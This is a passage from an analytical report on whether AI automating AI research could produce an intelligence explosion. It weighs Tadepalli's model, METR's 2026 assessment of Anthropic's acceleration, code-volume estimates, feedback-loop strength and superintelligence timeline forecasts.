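|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the capability condition holds, so AI takes over tasks quickly enough but does not run efficiently enough. Only the efficiency condition holds in 7%, and neither holds in the remaining 7%.

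The median of 2.01 summarizes the capability returns better than the main estimate of 3.45. For example, the main estimate uses a sigma of 0.61, while the draws are spread evenly from 0 to 0.83. In most draws, human tasks therefore hold back research more severely than in the main estimate.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share. For example, one of the four efficiency estimates includes only innovations that help equally at every scale, and it is far lower than the other three. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. With the same spread, the efficiency condition would then hold in about 70% of the draws instead of 56%.

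The simulation is more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress is the input whose uncertainty matters most. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

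Even this result depends on how Tadepalli set up the simulation, which varies the numbers but never the four assumptions used to convert time horizons into a human-only share. If those assumptions are wrong, the capability condition is much less certain than the table suggests.

### Whether longer tasks are simply harder

The assumption that longer tasks are harder has some support. A long task usually has more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. Tadepalli cites a model by Ord in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each unit of time the task would take a human, so its success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer.

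But some tasks are long because they are tedious, and some short tasks need unusually good judgement. Translating a large program into another programming language might take a person weeks, yet suit AI well because tests can check each part. Deciding which research project to abandon might take an experienced manager an hour, but a system with a time horizon of several weeks might still decide badly.

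METR's tasks are not a good test of this, because they lack most of the difficult features of real work. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". The average task scores 3.2, and none scores above 8. A computer can mark the results, and the tasks need little outside context. Rapid progress on them is therefore weak evidence about short tasks that require knowledge of a company's plans or have no agreed measure of success.

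If AI never learned to do some of these tasks, the human-only share would stop shrinking, say at 5%. The capability returns would eventually fall to zero, which rules out an explosion in Tadepalli's model, where an explosion requires acceleration to continue indefinitely. But research effort could still rise to a maximum of 20 times that of the human staff if sigma is 0, or about 2,200 times if sigma is 0.61. Tadepalli notes that no estimate of this sigma exists, and takes the value of 0.61 from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy. The speed-up under a permanent human bottleneck could therefore be modest or enormous.

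AI might also master the messier tasks, but more slowly. Under the main estimate, the capability condition would still hold if the time horizon for real research doubled every 14 months instead of every four. So the assumption can be quite inaccurate without changing the conclusion, as long as AI can eventually do every important task.

The data on task length are also thin. Tadepalli starts the Pareto tail at four hours, but only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than that. The longest takes 18.5 hours, so the sample contains nothing like a research project that lasts for months. If the tail starts at one hour, each doubling of the time horizon removes about 30% of the remaining human work instead of 60%, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting sigma to 0 has almost the same effect. Making both changes lowers the capability returns to about 0.5.

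Time horizons inside companies may not have reached this tail, since Naam's figure for OpenAI is only about 12 minutes at 80% reliability. Nobody knows how much human work each doubling of the time horizon removes when horizons are this short.

Tadepalli's model also assumes that human researchers are interchangeable. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there. But if the last human tasks need someone like Radford, moving hundreds of programmers to them would add little. The objection to counting weak AI researchers then applies to people too, and human tasks would limit progress more than the model implies.

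Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as an efficiency gain. The model also cannot represent what would happen if AI took over every task. However, it also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely.

### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

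Tadepalli keeps the number of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how hardware and the rest of the economy also respond. In this model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better software can help design better chips, which then help software research. Higher output also pays for more research and more computing power. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A software loop too weak to sustain an acceleration alone could therefore still contribute to one.

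In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the same work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much less steeply in hardware than in other sectors. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years.

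The 13% threshold assumes a sigma of 1, so extra work on automated tasks can always make up for less work on human ones. Without that substitution, people would still have to do the other 87% of the work in full, and the work would go only about 15% faster even if AI did its 13% instantly. With a sigma of 1, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would raise output about 2.5-fold (1,000^0.13), and a millionfold increase would raise it about sixfold. These gains are small for such large increases, but they have no ceiling, and the feedback loops can build on them.

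Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important. When sigma is below 1, each addition to the AI workforce raises output by a smaller percentage than the last, and growth fades unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. They show that automating tasks fast enough can offset this. The 13% figure is therefore not a forecast that an explosion will begin once AI can do that share of all work. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

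Chan and colleagues cite this work as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. It is better evidence for an explosion that includes hardware than for one from software alone. The economic loop can also start within one company. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies already use the revenue from better models to buy more chips and data.

More chips would also make Tadepalli's efficiency condition easier to meet, because they enlarge the AI workforce even if efficiency improves slowly. The tasks that only people can do would then be more likely to limit the pace of progress.

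### What records of individual tasks could show

AI companies could measure the human-only share directly. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI has automated each one. But it has published only totals. If it released the ratings for each category every few months, researchers could, without relying on time horizons, see how quickly the human-only share was shrinking. If it also released how long each task typically takes, they could check whether AI takes over short tasks before long ones.

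The pattern across categories would matter as much as the average. A steady decline in human work in every category would support Tadepalli's estimate. If AI took over most categories while a few hardly changed, a Baumol effect would be much more likely. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which take more resources to test.

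A company could estimate sigma by giving some research teams ten times as much AI labour while holding constant their staff, their computing power for experiments and the set of tasks that AI can do. If the teams achieved little more, the tasks left to humans would be a severe bottleneck. If they achieved several times as much, extra AI work would be making up for scarce human work.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for staff numbers by seniority and by role (researcher or engineer). These numbers, together with records of who produced the most important advances, could show whether progress depends more on the size of the workforce or on a few exceptional people. If a few people produced most of the advances, huge numbers of AI systems with average research ability would be less valuable than their headcount suggests.

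The most valuable measurement for Tadepalli's model is how quickly AI research of a fixed quality comes to need less computing power. A company could give each new model the same research tasks and record how much computing power it used to reach an acceptable result. This would measure efficiency on the work that matters for the feedback loop rather than on science questions.

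## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies publish few records of individual research tasks, but in 2026 evaluators at METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic's overall pace. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has a large effect. It doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more chips and staff, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still double the pace.

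### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic had some reason to want to look fast, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited the evaluators, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

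The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because very weak models all score about 0% and very strong ones all score about 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

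According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration a measurement error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

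Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace. Including unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from an earlier 1.7 or so to about 1.9.

All these figures describe "well-specified tasks", which have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that nobody knows how well they apply to more complex work. This limitation is serious because messier tasks are the most likely to hold research back.

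Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very unsure what to make of it.

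Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The two organisations therefore disagreed more about how to describe a number close to 2 than about the size of the speed-up. The description mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

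### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This guess rests partly on the redacted evidence, and several people have proposed explanations that give AI a smaller role.

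Anthropic may have benefited late from an advance that OpenAI had made earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by practising problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and large-scale training in reasoning could explain both cases.

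This explanation fits the sparse public data about as well as METR's does. It doesn't explain why the same advance would reach Anthropic more than a year later. Unlike METR's explanation, it predicts that Anthropic's pace will now stay roughly constant until somebody makes another advance of that size.

A larger model could also have produced part of the gain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, progress still accelerated, but some of the 1.9 comes from a one-time jump. The chart has too few models to distinguish a jump plus a moderate change of slope from a larger change of slope. Epoch AI faced the same difficulty when it tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It compared seven curve shapes, including a straight line, a line with one break and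 several curves that steepen continuously.

The most important alternative for an intelligence explosion concerns computing power for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them more chips, so that they can test the extra ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the extra chips reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The calculation uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

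pace of software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its research computing power, the pace of research doubles. If the company does not add computing power, the pace rises by only 46%, since 2^0.55 is 1.46.

Only the 46% counts toward a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips, though one could reasonably credit AI with the whole doubling because the company added the chips in response to AI's help. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle how much the added chips contributed, because the computing power used to train a company's final models can grow at a different rate from the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli infers the extra research chips from Anthropic's incentives, so data on the company's actual use could change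 the conclusion in either direction.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Code volume gives a separate estimate of how much AI helps. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

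Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has calculated what the figure implies, although some colleagues there disagree with the assumptions. In the simplest version, Kwa (2026) supposes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that AI helps with nothing else:

gain in a researcher's output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent on code) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The eightfold gain shrinks so much because the other half of the job, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting their results, hasn't become faster.

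Kwa finds that estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research hardly depend on the elasticity of substitution (sigma), which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

| Sigma between code and other work | Code written per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent on code | Gain in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
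| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers spend little time on it and turn to whatever is holding them up. They could produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding 23 times as productive. In the last row, code is a good substitute, so researchers spend most of their time on it and need a much smaller gain per hour. The differences in coding time and productivity per hour nearly cancel. If code could not replace other work at all, researchers would never want more than twice as much of it, so the eightfold rise rules out that case.

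The calculation is more sensitive to how valuable the extra code is. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per finished task, though with a wide margin of error. Dividing by that factor reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times and the gain in output to about 2. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa mentions a colleague who habitually redoes a project's entire statistical method to check a single result. However, the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help outside coding, and even a 1.3-fold speedup there would raise the estimated gain from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

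Research also depends on computing power, so if that stays fixed, the pace of research rises by less than researchers' productivity. Eight times as much code corresponds to a 2.83-fold gain in output per researcher. In Greenblatt's formula, that gain makes research 1.77 times as fast with the same computing power. To double the pace without more computing power, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive.

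The result is very close to the 1.8-fold speed-up that METR's figures imply, and the two estimates use different evidence, but the match is partly luck. Kwa's method gives only 1.4 to 1.5 with the correction for longer code. Kwa's estimate also describes researchers in the spring, whose work affects a model's scores only after the company has trained and tested that model.

Surveys are weaker evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. People can even think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source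 developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, so the trial is a reason to discount the fourfold figure but not to ignore it.

### The research that people still direct

The share of OpenAI's research computing power used for AI coding rose a hundredfold, which shows how quickly researchers have adopted these tools but not how much of the research AI can do. Anthropic's results on particular tasks are better evidence of that, and they suggest that AI is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them.

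With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which AI must make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test provides little evidence about research where nobody has yet decided what to optimise.

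Anthropic also had a group of AI agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

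To test judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn during an investigation. It showed each AI model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second model, which could see how the investigation ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, so these scores don't mean that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and the improvement over five months is more meaningful than either score.

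Anthropic argues that research judgement may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still choose its direction. This is a better argument for a large speed-up than for research that keeps accelerating, because the human share of the work would limit the pace unless it kept shrinking.

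### Whether the loop sustains itself

A one-off speed-up in research can look the same for a year as the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI doubled the pace of research and then stopped becoming more useful to researchers, progress would continue at twice the old pace, and a chart of it would bend once. If each improvement in AI instead sped up research further, by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, the line would keep bending upwards. METR has measured one bend, which could fit either case.

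Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress gets faster as AI improves, even with human labour, training compute and other outside inputs held constant. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is much stricter than the usual meaning.) Nobody has observed progress with these inputs held constant, because leading AI companies have kept adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying the returns to research, the gain in AI capability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. For the acceleration to be self-sustaining, the product must be above 1.

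When capability is measured in index points, their condition is roughly that each point must make research at least 15% more productive. For example, this figure could arise if returns to research are 1 and doubling algorithmic efficiency adds five points. To keep up the pace, research effort then has to double each time efficiency doubles, so each of the five points has to raise it by about 15% (1.15^5 is 2.01). At their estimate of 9% a point, five points raise research effort by only 54%, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

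The 9% figure comes from engineers' reports and may be too high for research as a whole. At 9% a point, the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's poll would take about 16 points. If research as a whole became only 1.77 times as fast over those 16 points, the gain would be 3.6% a point, and the loop would have about a quarter of the strength it needs. That is a little above Naam's range of 10% to 20%, so the difference between engineers' output and the pace of research could explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

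METR's result points to a somewhat stronger loop. When feedback is weak, the speed-up equals 1 ÷ (1 − strength), so a lasting 1.8-fold speed-up implies a strength of 0.44. Tadepalli's correction for research chips lowers the speed-up to 1.46 and the strength to 0.32. If half the rise in the index came from training compute that kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have had to triple for the total to double, and the same method would give a strength of about 0.6.

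The calculation shows that a twofold speed-up can happen without a self-sustaining loop. None of these figures show that the loop is below the threshold, because the formula assumes that it is. A loop with a strength of 1.2 would also pass through a twofold speed-up on its way to larger ones.

The strength of the feedback loop is probably changing. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' claim that each gain in capability helps research less than the last, unless most of the new code is worth very little.

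After METR's report, Tom Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). The main change was that better AI now seems to add much more research labour than Davidson had thought. Davidson's view of how much extra labour increases total research effort changed less. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power limits progress, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

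Even that limited inference holds only if the speed-up came from labour rather than chips. If Anthropic's research computing power grew in step with its AI labour, as Tadepalli suspects, the speed-up doesn't show whether more labour can accelerate research without more chips. In either case, a doubling is consistent with the milder estimates of the bottleneck, such as the limit of five or six times today's pace that follows from the figures for US manufacturing.

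METR's measure could also make narrow progress look like a general acceleration, because it tracks well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at well-specified research tasks while its other abilities improved much more slowly.

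### Observations that would separate the positions

The three positions on returns to research lead to different predictions for the next few years. The table assumes companies keep adding staff and chips at about the current rate.

| Observation | Self-accelerating progress | Fading progress | Fast but limited acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain on the capabilities index | Keeps growing | Stays near its present level or falls | Grows, then levels off |
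| Extra research productivity from each index point | Rises above about 15% and stays there | Stays below 15% or shrinks | May exceed 15% for a time |
| Time from one model to its improved successor | Keeps shrinking | No clear prediction | Stops shrinking |

The first row is the easiest to check but the least decisive, because companies could also speed up by buying chips faster, so it needs to be read alongside figures for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort by multiplying each input's growth rate by its share of research spending and adding the results. If a company spent a third of its budget on staff that grew by 60% a year and two-thirds on computing power that grew by 150%, its research effort would grow by 120%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. This input should grow fastest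 as AI takes over the work, so leaving it out of an estimate would make a larger AI workforce look like higher returns.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would help test nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI already had its gain from reasoning models in 2024, and its researchers now have capable coding agents too. If the agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's scores should accelerate a second time. If OpenAI's scores kept rising at their previous rate while its researchers used agents just as heavily, late adoption of reasoning training would become the better explanation for Anthropic's acceleration.

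A company could also run an experiment, for example by having some teams work for a few months with the previous generation of models and the same number of chips. Comparing those teams with the rest would show how much one generation of AI adds to research when computing power doesn't grow, which is the quantity estimated at 9% and 15%. METR could not carry out a trial with and without AI because developers were so unwilling to give it up, but teams might accept this smaller sacrifice.

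All of this depends on tests that can still distinguish better models from worse ones. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later study of public models, warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If the best models become too capable for the tests to measure, an index could level off while progress was still accelerating, and an observer might mistake that for the slowdown that sceptics predict.

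## What the rate of returns implies for dates

The wait for superintelligence consists of the time until AI research is fully automated and the time from then until superintelligence. Returns to research determine much of the length of the second period, but they affect the first only to the extent that AI already does some of the research.

### Two dates and two rates of return

Suppose that full automation arrives at the start of either 2028 or 2040, and that r is then either 1.39 or 0.80. In the earlier calculation, a 512-fold improvement in software takes 17 months if r is 1.39 and 75 months if r is 0.80. If that improvement counts as superintelligence, these assumptions give four possible dates for it. The last column adds an eightfold jump in the pace of research at full automation, the median in Forethought's simulation.

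| Full automation | r | Superintelligence, no initial jump | Superintelligence, eightfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 1.39 | June 2029 | March 2028 |
| Start of 2028 | 0.80 | April 2034 | October 2028 |
| Start of 2040 | 1.39 | June 2041 | March 2040 |
| Start of 2040 | 0.80 | April 2046 | October 2040 |

Even without a jump, superintelligence arrives seven years earlier if automation happens in 2028 and progress then fades than if automation happens in 2040 and progress then accelerates. With the jump, everything after automation takes one-eighth as long, so the fading case takes about nine months instead of 75. Returns then change the arrival date by only seven months, while the date of automation changes it by 12 years. Whether returns are above or below 1 therefore does not by itself determine whether superintelligence is near or distant.

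The March dates are not realistic, because nine doublings in about two months would leave no time for training runs of today's length. The October dates depend heavily on the size of the jump. If the first doubling after automation took one or two months, as Forethought guesses, the fading case would need between 17 and 33 months. Some of the jump may also come before full automation, which would shorten the wait for automation instead of the wait after it. AI has probably already made Anthropic's progress nearly twice as fast.

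### How far software has to improve

The example's largest assumption is that a 512-fold gain in efficiency amounts to superintelligence. It might not, because a company could use the whole gain to run 512 times as many copies of the same AI researcher, none of them more intelligent than before. Chan and colleagues use the same 512-fold figure but call it "frustratingly" unclear how a measure of software quality should weigh efficiency against new capabilities. They also note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general.

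The next table repeats the calculation for larger gains, keeping r and the stock of chips constant.

| Gain needed | r of 1.39, no jump | r of 0.80, no jump | r of 0.80, eightfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512-fold | 17 months | 6 years | 9 months |
| 1 million-fold | 19 months | 38 years | 5 years |
| 1 billion-fold | 19 months | 159 years | 20 years |

The size of the improvement needed to reach superintelligence hardly affects the date if progress accelerates, because the later doublings take almost no time, but it matters more than anything else if progress fades. The value of r therefore makes little difference if superintelligence is just beyond the first automated researchers, but it can't be ignored if superintelligence is a billion-fold improvement away. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and software might reach its limits before the larger gains.

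A fixed stock of chips is the other assumption that makes fading progress look slow. If companies keep buying chips, the AI workforce grows even when software stands still. In the growth equation, software then settles into steady growth at a rate of:

growth rate of software quality = growth rate of chips × r ÷ (1 − r)

Returns slightly below 1 have very different implications from returns far below 1. With an r of 0.80, software doubles about four times for every doubling of chips. If the stock of chips doubled every year, the 512-fold gain would then take under three years without any initial jump, instead of more than six. With an r of 0.25, software would double only once for every three doublings of chips.

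### Returns before full automation

AI that does half of the research also benefits from its own improvements, so higher returns bring full automation forward. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates the size of this effect. Written with the report's symbols, the model's main equation is:

dA/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1 − β)

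Here f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and L is the human staff, who concentrate on the remaining tasks. C is computing power, α (alpha) is the effect of extra labour, and ζ (zeta) is the effect of extra computing power. As software improves and computing power grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that software efficiency was then improving fivefold a year. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Raising beta to 0.9, near the top of its range, makes diminishing returns much steeper but delays this only to about 2034, because companies keep adding chips. The date is also sensitive to how readily better software turns into automated tasks. It slips to 2036 only if efficiency has to improve about 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

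The midpoints of Kwa's ranges imply an r of about 0.3 on a fixed stock of chips, so progress would fade quickly after automation if the supply of chips stopped growing. The model still forecasts nearly complete automation in the early 2030s. Kwa does not use the model to date superintelligence, because it leaves out the possibility that AI becomes far better than people at choosing experiments. The parameter values are educated guesses, and the work took about 15 hours. The comparison between low and high beta is more useful than the forecast year.

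### Extrapolating to months-long projects

Chan and colleagues base their forecast on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. This length doubled about every seven months at first, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. If the faster trend continues, AI will complete tasks that take an expert several months by mid-2028. Many AI research projects take that long, so they expect much more automation within a few years and think that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously".

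A somewhat slower trend gives about the same date. The best model of April 2026 had a horizon of at least 16 hours. At Tadepalli's estimate of one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by mid-2028.

A bigger problem is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real research. Naam's figure for the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes in September 2026, at 80% reliability. To reach 500 hours, or three months of work, the horizon has to double about 11 times. That would take until mid-2029 at three months per doubling and until late 2030 at 131 days. If horizons grow as fast on real work as on benchmarks, even a very large gap between the two delays the forecast by only one to three years. Naam's evidence suggests that they grow more slowly on real work.

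### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed forecasts and revised them several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all coding. In the second, its "research taste" (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) catches up with that of the best human researchers. By the end of this stage, which is close to full automation, a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI systems. In the third, AI advances from there to superintelligence.

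The speed of the third stage depends on returns to AI research. In the model, progress accelerates without extra chips if AI's research taste improves faster than useful experiments become harder to find. Some simulated runs reach superintelligence within months, while others stall until more chips arrive. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automation of coding, and a 60% chance within three years.

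The forecasts for the first stage have moved much more than these. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He changed it because time horizons were growing faster and an impressive new model led him to think that a horizon of one year would be enough, instead of three.

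In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates were a twofold speed-up, a 20-fold speed-up at full automation of coding, and a doubling every five months of the gain (the speed-up minus 1). The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. This simple version gives May 2028. The forecasters' overall medians and ranges were:

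| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three months later, METR's study of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by roughly 1.7 times in November. The most aggressive of the three August forecasts had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by then at less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027. They put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

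They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| Method | AI matches the best human researchers |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extension of staff reports of how much more they produce with AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extension of the growing benefit from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
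| The full model, keeping only runs that fit the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Nearly all of the methods rely on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends this trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Five months of data are a weak basis for forecasting the next 16, particularly because the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

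The group's record also suggests some caution, because its forecast for 2025 was somewhat too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised that figure to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

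### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and top human experts in every field by 2030. Matching top experts in every field is a lower bar than superintelligence, which is usually defined as far surpassing the best humans.

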